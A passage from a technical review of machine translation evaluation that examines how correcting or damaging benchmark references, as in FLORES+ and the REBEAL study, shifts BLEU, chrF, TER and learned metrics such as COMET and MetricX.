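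The 8% figure comes from a real spelling difference. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* compares the South African Tsonga reference in FLORES+ with a new one in Xichangana, its Mozambican relative. Tsonga has "sw" where Xichangana has "sv", as in "leswaku" and "lesvaku". The letters "sw" occur 4,191 times in the Tsonga text's 52,443 words, or about once every 13 words. By the estimate above, this spelling change alone would cut a system's BLEU score by about a fifth.

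The measured fall was much larger. The same translations by NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language model, scored 18.91 spBLEU against the Tsonga reference and 5.81 against the Xichangana one, a fall of 69%. Their chrF++ score fell 26%, from 44.82 to 32.98. Spelling can account for only part of this, because the two varieties also differ in vocabulary and grammar. Different translators also made the two references independently, so the sentences would have differed even if the varieties were identical.

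In the study's other pair, Chichewa and Mozambican Nyanja, changing the reference reversed the ranking of Google and NLLB-200 on spBLEU. On the devtest sentences, Google scored 18.47 and NLLB-200 scored 15.59 against the Chichewa reference, but they scored 12.37 and 12.56 against the Mozambican one. Google stayed ahead on chrF++, although its lead shrank from 3.1 points to 0.3. The dev set shows the same pattern. The margins against the Mozambican reference are too small to show which system is better, but Google's lead against the Chichewa reference clearly depended on Chichewa forms.

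Some teams already adapt their data to the benchmark's spelling. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) describes extracting translated sentences from archival documents in extremely low-resource languages. The team converted Chuvash from the Latin script to the Cyrillic that FLORES uses. For Dogri, they had the coding agent Codex compare phonetic transcriptions with FLORES dev sentences and derive rules for rewriting the transcriptions in Devanagari. A system trained on such text would tend to spell like the current reference. If OLDI later accepted a different Dogri spelling, the system's scores would fall until someone converted the training text again.

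### HTER, a revision made to fit the output

Snover and colleagues revised references in 2006 because they reasoned that TER overstates the number of errors. An ordinary reference is only one of many correct translations. They considered the fairest reference to be the correct translation closest to the output, so they asked people to write it. They called TER against this reference HTER, for human-targeted translation edit rate.

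The study used 100 Arabic sentences from a 2004 evaluation, each with four English references, and the outputs of one of the best systems and one of the weaker ones. Four native English speakers, who did not need to know Arabic, edited the outputs as little as possible to make them fluent and match the meaning of the references. Each sentence took three to seven minutes. Other annotators then checked these targeted references without seeing the original outputs. They changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, which raised HTER a little because the first editors had tended to be lenient.

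Average TER fell by a third, from 49.6 against the four ordinary references to 33.5 against the targeted one, although the outputs stayed the same. Most of the reduction came from substitutions, which fell from 25.8 to 14.6 per 100 words, presumably because many had been synonyms.

Snover and colleagues also correlated the scores with human ratings of fluency and accuracy for the 200 translated sentences. METEOR, in the last row, is an overlap metric that also matches words by their stems.

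| Metric | One ordinary reference | Four ordinary references | One targeted reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TER | 0.390 | 0.539 | 0.630 |
| BLEU | 0.325 | 0.391 | 0.579 |
| METEOR | 0.493 | 0.550 | 0.602 |

All three metrics agreed best with human judges when they used the targeted reference. The human ratings were noisy, and the two judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.478, less than HTER correlated with their average.

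These results are twenty years old and come from two systems and one language pair. They also concern a different kind of revision from FLORES+. HTER needs a new reference for every output, so each system is scored against its own references. A corrected benchmark uses the same references for all systems, and its revisers ideally never see any system's output. The paraphrased references that Freitag and colleagues tested are closer to FLORES+.

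The finding that much depends on the reviser does carry over. The four annotators' average HTER ranged from 29.9 to 36.4, and more experienced annotators in a pilot study had cut the error rate by half instead of a third. The choice of an ordinary reference also affects scores. When Snover and colleagues scored sentences against just one of the four references, that choice gave a standard deviation of 8.1 points in TER and 8.9 in BLEU. Averaging over many sentences removes much of this variation, but not the effect of a reviser's consistent preference for one spelling.

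### Tokenisation

BLEU counts tokens, the units into which software splits a text, and the way the text is split can affect the score as much as a correction does. For example, the coat sentence could end with a full stop in both the output and the reference, with "Monday" again changed to "Sunday". If the software splits only at spaces, "Monday." is one token and BLEU is 84.1, as before. If it separates the full stop, the corrected word is no longer last, so the change breaks more matching sequences and BLEU is 75.1.

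In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's WMT 2017 translations in 12 directions, processing output and reference with three common tokenisation schemes. The scores for the same translations differed by about one BLEU point on average, and the largest difference was 1.8, for German to English. Many papers at the time reported smaller gains for a new method. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both texts, which Post thought was an easy mistake for researchers to make, raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

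Tokenisation makes a much greater difference when the text does not look like ordinary European prose. SacreBLEU gives one set of Japanese translations a score of 2.1 with its default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) reports a similar problem with glosses, which are written labels for signs. One pair of gloss sequences scored 25.61 by default and 10.18 with tokenisation turned off, because the default tokeniser split symbols from the labels and the symbols counted as extra matches.

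To keep researchers from preparing references themselves, Post wrote SacreBLEU, which downloads standard test sets, applies its own tokenisation and prints a signature recording the settings. It is now the usual tool for published scores, and for FLORES it offers the word-piece tokeniser behind spBLEU. The Mozambican team followed current practice in September 2026 by keeping the system outputs, recomputing every score with version 2.6.0 and printing the settings. By default, SacreBLEU ignores capitalisation for TER but not for BLEU or chrF. If a reference is corrected from "monday" to "Monday", an output that still has "monday" is therefore marked as having a wrong word in BLEU but is not penalised in TER.

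Small choices still matter when systems are close. Before entering a 2026 translation contest, Alamr and colleagues standardised the punctuation at the end of one system's sentences. This raised its score by 0.24 spBLEU, more than the 0.21 points separating their three best individual systems.

The signature does not show which version of a reference was used. Post described an early case in which the WMT 2014 organisers removed faulty material from the English–German test set, leaving 2,737 sentences, then corrected and restored it in a later version with 3,004. Many researchers did not say which version they had used. Post's original signature named the test set, but the current one records the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the software version. If a researcher supplies the Hausa reference as a file, the original and corrected texts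 produce the same signature, so the paper has to name the FLORES+ release separately.

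## How a revised reference enters COMET and other learned metrics

BLEU, chrF and TER compare the words or letters of an output with those of the reference. COMET turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so the effect of correcting a reference depends on how much the correction changes those numbers. Nobody can work this out by hand for a real sentence, but the metric's design shows where the reference enters, and several experiments have measured how the score changes when researchers replace or damage the reference.

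### COMET step by step

COMET relies on an encoder, a neural network that converts text into vectors (lists of numbers). Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, used XLM-RoBERTa, which learned many languages by predicting words hidden from ordinary text. Calculating a score takes four steps:

1. The encoder processes the source, the output and the reference separately. For each piece of a word, it produces one vector from each of its layers.
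2. COMET averages these vectors across layers, with weights learned in training, and then across all the pieces of a text. Each text is now a single vector: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference.
3. COMET joins six vectors into one long input: h, r, the products h × s and h × r, and the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|. It calculates the products and differences entry by entry.
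4. A small network converts this input into a score.

During training, Rei and colleagues adjusted the networks to minimise the squared difference between the score and a human rating of the same translation.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the effect of correcting a reference. Suppose the machine translation's vector h is (0.6, 0.2), the source's vector s is (0.5, 0.2), and a correction changes the reference's vector r from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.7).

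| Part of the input | Old reference | Corrected reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| r | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.7 |
| h × s | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.04 |
| h × r | 0.30, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.14 |
| \|h − s\| | 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.0 |
| \|h − r\| | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Revising the reference changes three of the six parts of the input to COMET's final network. The machine translation is now far from the reference but as close to the source as before, and how much the score falls depends on the weight the network gives to each part.

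COMET's design favours the reference, since the input contains the reference embedding r itself but not the source embedding s. Adding s improved agreement with human raters in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and there by an average of just 0.0009 in Kendall's tau. Rei and colleagues reasoned that the most important information comes from the reference. They still found the products and differences involving the source useful. In a version trained only on translations out of English, adding the source this way raised tau by 0.02 to 0.05 for those directions and by 0.11 to 0.16 for translations into English.

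That version used a simpler formula, in which the effect of a bad reference has a limit. It measures the distance from the output to the source, d_s, and to the reference, d_r, and calculates

score = 1 / (1 + f), where f = 2 × d_r × d_s / (d_r + d_s)

If both distances are 0.5, the score is 0.67. If the reference moves away until d_r is 2, the score falls to 0.56. The score stays above 0.5 however far the reference moves, because the output is still close to the source. The COMET models in common use are the four-step kind, which has no such limit.

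### How xCOMET and MetricX differ

COMET reduces each text to one vector before comparing them. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, instead gave the encoder the texts joined together, so that it can relate individual words to each other. xCOMET makes three passes: the output with the source, with the reference, and with both. Each pass produces a score between 0 and 1 and labels every piece of the output as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. xCOMET averages the labels over the passes and converts the errors into a fourth score, modelled on MQM:

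error score = (25 − minor errors − 5 × major errors − 10 × critical errors) / 25, or 0 if this is negative

The final score is a weighted sum, with 1/9 for the source pass, 1/3 for each of the other two passes and 2/9 for the error score. Revising the reference leaves the source pass unchanged but can change the other three terms, which carry 8/9 of the weight.

MetricX, developed at Google, also processes the texts together. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, joined the source, the output and the reference into one labelled text and trained the language model mT5 to predict an MQM score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Some training examples lacked the reference and some lacked the source, to teach the model to rely less on a poor reference. There is slight evidence that this worked. On Chinese-to-English translations with references known to be poor, the metric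 trained on this mixture ordered pairs of translations as the raters did 0.5 percentage points more often. With newly collected references, the gain was only 0.04 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, replaced mT5, which supports 101 languages, with Gemma 3, which supports over 140. They also added the names of the source and target languages to the input, and the country when a language has several major dialects. This could help with a corrected FLORES text in a variety close to a larger language, if the model has learned that variety.

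### Why a spelling fix should matter less, and where it doesn't

When the reviser changed "gray" to "grey" in the coat sentence, BLEU fell from 100 to 50. COMET's score should change much less. Its encoder learned by filling gaps in text, and both spellings fit the same gaps, so it gives them similar vectors. Step 2 then averages the changed word's vector with those of the other seven words, which shrinks the effect further.

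The same mechanism can hide corrections that matter. "Monday" and "Sunday" also appear in the same contexts, as do most pairs of names or numbers. Guerreiro and colleagues note that earlier COMET models were weak at detecting wrong numbers and names. If a reviser corrects the day in a reference, the COMET score may hardly change, even though the meaning has.

The argument about spelling also assumes that the encoder learned from plenty of text in the language. Otherwise, it can't have learned that two spellings are the same word. It splits an unfamiliar word into short pieces, and a respelling produces different pieces whose vectors may not be close to the originals.

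This helps explain why COMET failed on the Swiss German sentences described earlier. Aepli and colleagues point out that XLM-RoBERTa had no Swiss German in its training data, while the human ratings used to train COMET included Standard German, which may bias the metric towards Standard German spelling. They also cite evidence that learned metrics still depend partly on surface overlap with the reference. They tried training the encoder further on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web and adding random typos to 15% of the words in COMET's training examples. These changes made the metric more robust, but Aepli and colleagues concluded that it still had much room for improvement.

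Most languages in FLORES have less text online than German. At least 60 or so of its 204 languages are not supported by Gemma 3. Human ratings cover far fewer languages than Gemma 3 does. MetricX-25 was trained on ratings from nearly 50 language pairs, and only five of those pairs had MQM ratings. For a language that neither Gemma 3 nor these ratings cover, COMET's design gives no reason to expect a spelling correction to have a small effect on the score, so the effect has to be measured.

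### Replacing the source or the reference

A metric that receives the source could use it to detect a faulty reference. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested how much learned metrics use the source. They took 6,902 correct translations in 14 language directions, eight into English and six out of it. They scored each translation with its own source and reference, then with the source swapped for that of an unrelated sentence, and then with only the reference swapped.

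| Metric | Correct source and reference | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference | Effect of reference ÷ effect of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 10.4 |
| xCOMET (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET gave an average score of 0.84 to translations that matched the reference but not the source sentence. It gave 0.45 to correct translations when the reference was wrong. The reference had a larger effect than the source in 99.5% of the examples, which fits COMET's design, since it leaves out the raw source vector.

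When a COMET score hardly changes after a reference is corrected, COMET therefore probably had not used the source to discount the error. In the same case, xCOMET and MetricX-24 might have done so.

In MetricX-24, the reference had 1.7 times the effect of the source for translation into English, but the two had about equal effects for translation out of English. The out-of-English result is more relevant to FLORES corrections, because correcting a language's file revises the references for translation into that language, often from English. The ratio of reference effect to source effect out of English ranged from 0.8 for German to 1.7 for Russian, and the study covered no low-resource language. For COMET, the ratio was above 8 in every direction.

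Gain and colleagues argue that the ratio should be well below 1, since the source defines what a translation has to convey and the reference is only one way of expressing it. The main counterargument is that, in practice, relying on the reference tends to improve agreement with human raters, because references are usually right and comparing two texts in the same language is easier than comparing across languages. But the improvement can be small in well-resourced languages. For English to German, the version of MetricX-25 that uses references ordered 55.7% of translation pairs as the raters did, compared with 55.0% for the version without references. The counterargument is weakest when a reference contradicts its source, which is the kind of error revisers try to correct.

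These experiments replaced whole sentences, so the ratios do not show how the metrics respond to a typical correction, which changes a few words.

### Seven kinds of damage

REBEAL, the November 2026 benchmark in which Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged good references, includes smaller changes. The references are human-edited translations from WMT24++, an extended version of the 2024 WMT test set. Kim and colleagues removed very short segments and balanced social media, news, speech and literature, which left 705 segments each for English to German, English to Chinese and English to Korean.

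Kim and colleagues produced seven damaged versions of the references. Rules produced most kinds of damage, but GPT-5.5 rewrote sentences to reverse their negation and supplied the replacement names. Native speakers then compared 300 pairs of clean and damaged references per language. They preferred the clean reference in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties.

The main measure is the violation rate, the share of segments for which a metric scores the same output higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. The table shows averages over the three languages.

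| Damage to the reference | chrF | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters reversed or deleted in some words | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Some phrases left in English | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Translation into a third language | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Neighbouring sentence used instead | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
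| Names replaced by other names | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Average of all seven | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Average without names | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the newer learned metrics are more robust than chrF depends entirely on the swapped names. Without them, chrF has the lowest rate of the five reference-based metrics in the study. The study also included BERTScore, an older metric that compares word vectors, and UniTE, a learned metric related to xCOMET.

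A score can be unstable even when the violation rate is low, because a large fall counts as a success. When Kim and colleagues garbled the letters in 30% of a reference's words, MetricX-24 scores worsened by 6.2 points on average. MQM deducts 5 points for a major error in the translation, but here the translation was unchanged and only the reference had typos. Correcting such typos in a benchmark would sharply improve every system's score. Real spelling corrections are much milder and usually turn one plausible word into another.

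The violation rate also doesn't measure whether a metric uses the source. A metric that ignored the reference would have a rate of zero, because its score would never rise.

### References in the wrong language

Apart from the swapped names, the learned metrics did worst when the reference was in an unrelated language, such as Chinese instead of German. MetricX-24 scores worsened by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 7.1 when the reference was a neighbouring sentence in the right language. xCOMET's violation rate was 0.21 for Korean and 0.04 for Chinese. For German, xCOMET scores against wrong-language references were 0.83 for the shortest segments and 0.24 for the longest.

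Kim and colleagues treat this tolerance of wrong-language references as a failure and attribute it to the multilingual encoders. But the wrong-language reference still translated the right sentence, so an encoder that gives similar vectors to the same meaning in different languages would be expected to find a good match. The output had not become any worse either. The tolerance is instead a problem because a learned metric may produce normal-looking scores when a benchmark file contains text in the wrong language or variety, while chrF would fall sharply.

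Kim and colleagues detected some bad references by measuring the gap between each learned metric's score and that of the quality estimation model built on the same encoder. A wide gap distinguished damaged from clean references well when phrases were left in English or the reference was the wrong sentence, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For swapped names, the gap from xCOMET worked no better than chance, at 0.52. Maintainers could use such gaps to choose which sentences to check by hand, in languages that both models handle.

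### The swapped names

According to Kim and colleagues, all the metrics fail to detect errors in names. In 98% of segments, chrF was higher against the reference with swapped names, and the average rise was 43 points. They call this "metric subversion", meaning that the metric gives the error a higher score.

Exchanging names cannot raise chrF by that much. The average German reference in REBEAL has about 47 words and punctuation marks, or roughly 250 letters. Replacing an eight-letter name changes about 4% of the reference's character sequences, so the score can move by about 4 points, and it should usually fall because a good output contains the original name. Yet chrF rose by an average of 49 points in the third of segments with the fewest names.

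The other results can be used to estimate how closely the outputs matched these references. chrF cannot fall below 0, so if a wrong-language reference lowered the average German score by 52.6 points, the average score against the clean references must have been at least 52.6. Adding the rise from swapped names gives a minimum average score against the swapped references, if segments with names scored about the same as the others.

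| Target language | Fall with wrong-language reference | Rise with swapped names | Minimum score against swapped references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 52.6 | 32.8 | 85.4 |
| Chinese | 37.4 | 44.1 | 81.5 |
| Korean | 30.1 | 52.9 | 83.0 |

In the coat sentence, replacing "gray" with "blue" left chrF at 78.3. Scores above 80 therefore mean that the outputs and the swapped references were almost the same text, apart from a few words. We would expect this if the names had been swapped in the system's own output, or in a similarly worded translation, and not in the clean reference. That would also explain why the rise shrank from 49 points to 33 as the number of swapped names grew, because each swap removes part of a nearly perfect match.

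An example in the paper's appendix is consistent with this. The English source describes a device that runs for about four hours on a full charge. The clean German reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden". The version with swapped names is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", which has a different verb, word for "about" and structure. Of the other six damaged versions, four reuse recognisable parts of the clean sentence, and the remaining two are a Chinese translation and a neighbouring sentence. The source contains no name, so "Weber" presumably replaced "Voll" (fully), a capitalised first word that the software mistook for a name.

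GPT-5.5 cannot have caused the rewording, because the published prompt contains only a list of names and their types and an instruction to supply replacements. The different wording must already have been in the text where the names were swapped. Kim and colleagues checked that the swapped references were about as long as the clean ones, but a differently worded translation would pass that check too.

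It is still unclear which text this was. Kim and colleagues do not say which system's output they scored in the segment tests, and one German example cannot represent 425 German segments. But the arithmetic covers all three languages and makes it unlikely that names alone caused the result. Scoring each swapped reference against its clean partner would settle the question, because two texts that differ only in names should have a very high chrF.

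The xCOMET and MetricX-24 results for names have the same problem, since a reference worded like the output also raises their scores. In a cleaner test, Guerreiro and colleagues changed only the names in English translations. xCOMET's scores typically fell by around 20 points out of 100, and it marked no error in only 4% to 10% of cases, which suggests that it does respond to names. However, that test put the wrong name in the translation, where xCOMET could check it against both the source and the reference. A wrong name in the reference is harder to detect, and no sound measurement of that case exists yet.

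The problem also affects an experiment that Kim and colleagues present as support. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B each English source with a clean or damaged reference and asked it to translate. Swapped names moved its output only 1.4 TER points further from the clean reference, compared with 23 to 25 points for every other kind of damage. Kim and colleagues infer that a translation model discounts wrong names but the metrics do not. If the swapped references were also worded differently, that comparison mixes the effect of the wrong names with the effect of the new wording.

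### What happens to the rankings

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with clean and with damaged references. The table shows how many of the 36 system pairs changed order in German, Chinese and Korean.

| Metric | Swapped names | Wrong language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | 7, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 1 |
| BERTScore | 6, 7, 5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| UniTE | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 3 |
| xCOMET | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 3 |
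| MetricX-24 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 4 |

For the other five kinds of damage, at most 2 of the 36 pairs changed order. The largest effect, 8 pairs for chrF in Chinese, came from the doubtful references. If these were made by swapping names in one system's output, that system had an advantage over the other eight, and if they were made from a separate translation, systems with similar wording had the advantage. Either way, the rankings changed at least partly because the reference had new wording, so we cannot tell from this count how much wrong names disturb a ranking.

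With wrong-language references, chrF ranked all nine systems exactly as before in German and Chinese. This is puzzling because German outputs share almost nothing with a Chinese reference except digits and a few Latin letters, so their scores should be close to zero and their order close to random. The order may have stayed the same because many references in the ranking test were undamaged, but Kim and colleagues do not report what share were damaged. Without that figure, the number of swapped pairs is hard to compare with the effect of any real correction.

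The paper says that damaged references change which system ranks first. Readers cannot check this because the ranking results give the number of swapped pairs but not the systems in them.

A more careful experiment had already shown that reference wording affects chrF much more than COMET. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) replaced human references with machine translations in which MQM annotators had found no errors. They never used a system's own output to score it. On average across English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, agreement with human raters on individual segments fell by 20% for chrF, 6% for BLEU and 3% for COMET. The share of system pairs in the same order as the human ranking fell from 74% to 61% for chrF and from 69% to 68% for COMET.

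Vamvas and colleagues also isolated the effect of training on human ratings. They tested Prism, a metric that uses a translation model to estimate how likely the output and the reference are to be paraphrases. With machine-translated references, Prism's agreement with raters fell by 4.9%, but by only 2.3% after it was trained on human ratings. A team found traces of Google Translate in the Hausa references in FLORES. Replacing such references should therefore change COMET's ranking of systems less than chrF's, at least in languages that COMET has learned well.

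### How good human references are

REBEAL's kinds of damage come from an audit of real references. In WMT's yearly evaluations, annotators mark errors in the human reference the same way they do in the systems' outputs, so Kim and colleagues could rank the reference among the systems. They collected results from nine evaluations between 2022 and 2024.

| Year | Direction | Rank of the reference | Segments with an error |
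| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% and 36% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% and 48% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
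| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

A human reference came first in five of the six evaluations in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. The 2022 and 2024 English-to-German evaluations each have two entries because they used two references.

The share of segments with errors, which ranged from 19% to 87%, is a weaker indicator of quality than the ranks. The 2022 English-to-Chinese reference ranked first even though annotators found errors in 86% of its segments. In that evaluation, three annotators examined each segment instead of one, so they had more chances to find errors. The best systems' lead in 2024 was also small, between 0.13 and 0.43 MQM points per segment, which is less than one minor error.

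If a system translates even slightly better than the reference, a metric that treats the reference as the ideal will penalize some of its improvements. The newest systems in the audit date from 2024 and today's models are stronger, so this probably happens more often now in well-resourced languages. The audit includes no low-resource languages, where systems are weaker but references are probably worse too.

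Most of the errors were mild. Typos and similar slips were the most common of REBEAL's seven types, at 143 per 1,000 segments, and annotators rated only 1% of them as major. Added content appeared 22 times per 1,000 segments, and about half of these cases were major. In the three evaluations that counted wrong names separately, they made up between 3% and 15% of the errors in the references. In 87% of the segments with a wrong name, only one name was wrong. The seven types together account for a median of 38% of reference errors. The rest are mainly style errors, which are almost never major, and mistranslations that fit no narrower type. These mistranslations are often major.

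Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect of naturally flawed references, using the two human translations in the 2024 English-to-German evaluation. They treated one as a system output and scored it against the other, in only the 288 segments where annotators had found no errors in the output. The reference had errors in 215 of these segments and none in the other 73.

| Metric | Reference without errors | Flawed reference |
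| --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | 59.9 | 52.2 |
| xCOMET | 0.961 | 0.910 |
| CometKiwi (quality estimation) | 0.963 | 0.895 |

xCOMET, CometKiwi and chrF scores were all lower where the reference was flawed, although the translation being scored was sound throughout. CometKiwi does not use the reference, yet its score fell further than xCOMET's, so the segments with flawed references must differ in other ways. Perhaps sentences that are hard to translate cause errors in references and also lower scores in general. The fall in xCOMET's score therefore cannot be attributed to the reference, and part of chrF's fall may also come from these other differences.

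Kim and colleagues also report that chrF's correlation with MQM fell from 0.14 with sound references to −0.16 with flawed ones, while MetricX-24's barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. These figures are hard to interpret. If annotators found no errors in any of the 288 translations, all of them have the same MQM score, and the correlation is undefined. The reported correlations must come from other segments or other ratings, which the paper does not describe.

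## What the corrections to FLORES in four African languages measured

*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* describes a real correction of text in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu, all low-resource languages. REBEAL's damaged references were in German, Chinese and Korean.

### Who corrected the text and what they found

Volunteers reviewed the text in their native languages. They were university students and researchers with degrees in computing and linguistics. They compared each translation with the English sentence, looked for mistranslations, omissions, additions and grammatical mistakes, and judged whether the translation was clear and flowed naturally. They then rewrote the sentences they had marked, following OLDI's translation guidelines. The paper mentions no second reviewer and does not measure agreement between reviewers. Because the guidelines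 covered flow as well as errors, some of the changes may be rewordings of acceptable sentences.

Some of the original translations were plainly wrong. In two of them, the translator took a proper name apart and translated the pieces:

| English | Original FLORES text | Literal meaning | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned Parenthood (a US health organisation) | Iyayen Tsararru (Hausa) | planned parents | Planned Parenthood |
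| Whitehall (a London street) | Odongeni Olumhlophe (isiZulu) | at the white wall | e-Whitehall |

The "e-" in the isiZulu correction is a prefix that marks a place. The Hausa sentence mentions Planned Parenthood twice, and the original used a different word order each time. The Hausa text also often had plain "b" and "d" where the standard alphabet has the hooked letters "ɓ" and "ɗ". When a system spells such a word correctly, BLEU and TER count it as a mismatch.

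Most of the Northern Sotho text was accurate and needed only small changes, but a few errors were serious. One sentence about a Caesarean section implied that a girl named Nadia was both the baby and the patient. Another mentioned scientific tools but left out the word "scientific". The reviewers also corrected spellings ("tswarelo" became "tshwarelo") and split words that the translators had run together ("begona" became "be gona").

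Many of the changes in Xitsonga and isiZulu were to vocabulary. The Xitsonga text kept the English "Type 1" in its name for diabetes and took its phrase for "president" from isiZulu. The isiZulu text had three words for January ("January", "uJanuwari" and "uMasingana"), and the reviewers chose "uMasingana" throughout. They also corrected verb tenses and prefixes.

Abdulmumin and colleagues do not count the errors by type, so readers cannot tell how much of the measured change came from correcting wrong meanings and how much from substituting preferred words or spellings.

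They also suspected that much of the Hausa text was machine-translated, because many sentences were incoherent. To check, they translated the English again with Google Translate and compared the output with the FLORES text. Few sentences matched exactly, but several wrong word choices appeared in both. The shared errors suggest machine translation but do not prove it, since a hurried human translator could also have rendered "Planned Parenthood" word by word, and Google Translate may have changed since the FLORES text was produced. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test other translation tools. Some of the new Google translations were better than the FLORES text.

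### How much text changed

The researchers made an old-against-new comparison with TER, BLEU and COMET, using only the sentences that they had corrected.

| Language and set | Sentences corrected | TER | BLEU | COMET | Token divergence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa dev | 632 (63.4%) | 19.2 | 72.0 | 54.1 | 24.7 |
| Hausa devtest | 70 (6.9%) | 40.4 | 56.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Northern Sotho dev | 67 (6.7%) | 22.4 | 68.5 | 55.2 | 28.9 |
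| Northern Sotho devtest | 62 (6.1%) | 21.2 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 28.0 |
| Xitsonga devtest | 83 (8.2%) | 20.9 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 27.4 |
| isiZulu dev | 190 (19.1%) | 17.2 | 76.3 | 53.0 | 23.7 |
| isiZulu devtest | 226 (22.3%) | 23.6 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 31.8 |

The paper gives no figures for the Xitsonga dev set.

Token divergence compares the sets of distinct words and punctuation marks in the two texts:

divergence = tokens found in only one of the texts / all distinct tokens in either text

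The two versions of the coat sentence, one with "gray" and one with "blue", have nine distinct words between them. Those two words each appear in only one version, so the divergence is 2/9, or 22.2%. TER for the same change is 12.5. Divergence tends to be higher than TER because it counts both the old word and the new one. It ignores word order and counts each distinct word only once, so replacing the same misspelling in fifty sentences adds no more than replacing it in one.

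Similar TER scores can come from different amounts of editing. On average, the reviewers made 6.6 edits per corrected devtest sentence in Northern Sotho and 3.9 in isiZulu, yet TER is slightly higher in isiZulu. The corrected isiZulu sentences have about 16 words each, and the Northern Sotho ones have about 31 shorter words, so each isiZulu edit adds about twice as much to TER.

The reviewers changed nearly two-thirds of the Hausa dev set but only 7% of the Hausa devtest set, although both come from the same translation project. The published paper does not explain the difference, but an earlier draft of *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* may help explain it. The draft lists 538 corrected Hausa sentences in the dev set and none in devtest, and marks the Hausa work as unfinished. The published version adds 70 corrected devtest sentences, with about ten edits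 each, compared with about five in the dev set.

The low share of corrected sentences is weak evidence that the Hausa devtest references are now reliable, because the published figures fit two explanations. The reviewers may have had time to fix only the worst devtest sentences. If devtest was originally as faulty as dev, about 640 of its sentences needed correction, and most still do. Or most of the devtest text may have been sound, with a small number of very bad sentences.

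The scores show only that the text changed, although Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that the metrics showed "significant improvements". TER and BLEU would be much the same if the reviewers had changed the same number of words and made the sentences worse. The evidence of improvement is the reviewers' judgement and the examples they published, which are convincing where the original had the wrong meaning.

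The study scored no translation systems, so its figures cannot show whether the corrections change system rankings or the metrics' agreement with human raters. They can only help estimate how much the corrections could change a system's score.

### From the corrected sentences to the whole test set

All the scores in the table leave out the unchanged sentences, so they overstate the effect on a benchmark result. COMET's score for a test set is the average of its sentence scores, which makes the adjustment simple:

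change in test-set score = share of sentences corrected × average change on those sentences

Suppose the corrections raise a system's COMET score by 10 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, on each sentence the reviewers changed. In the Hausa devtest set, they changed 70 of 1,012 sentences, so the system's average score rises by 0.7 points. In the Hausa dev set, they changed 632 of 997, so it rises by 6.3 points.

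The last column of the next table similarly adjusts the TER between the old and new text. It divides the number of edits by the estimated length of the whole set, assuming uncorrected sentences are about as long as corrected ones.

| Language and set | Effect of a 10-point change on the corrected sentences | Edits between old and new text | Estimated TER over the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
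| Hausa dev | 6.3 | 3,107 | 12.2 |
| Hausa devtest | 0.7 | 711 | 2.8 |
| Northern Sotho dev | 0.7 | 472 | 1.5 |
| Northern Sotho devtest | 0.6 | 409 | 1.3 |
| Xitsonga devtest | 0.8 | 547 | 1.7 |
| isiZulu dev | 1.9 | 524 | 3.3 |
| isiZulu devtest | 2.2 | 879 | 5.3 |

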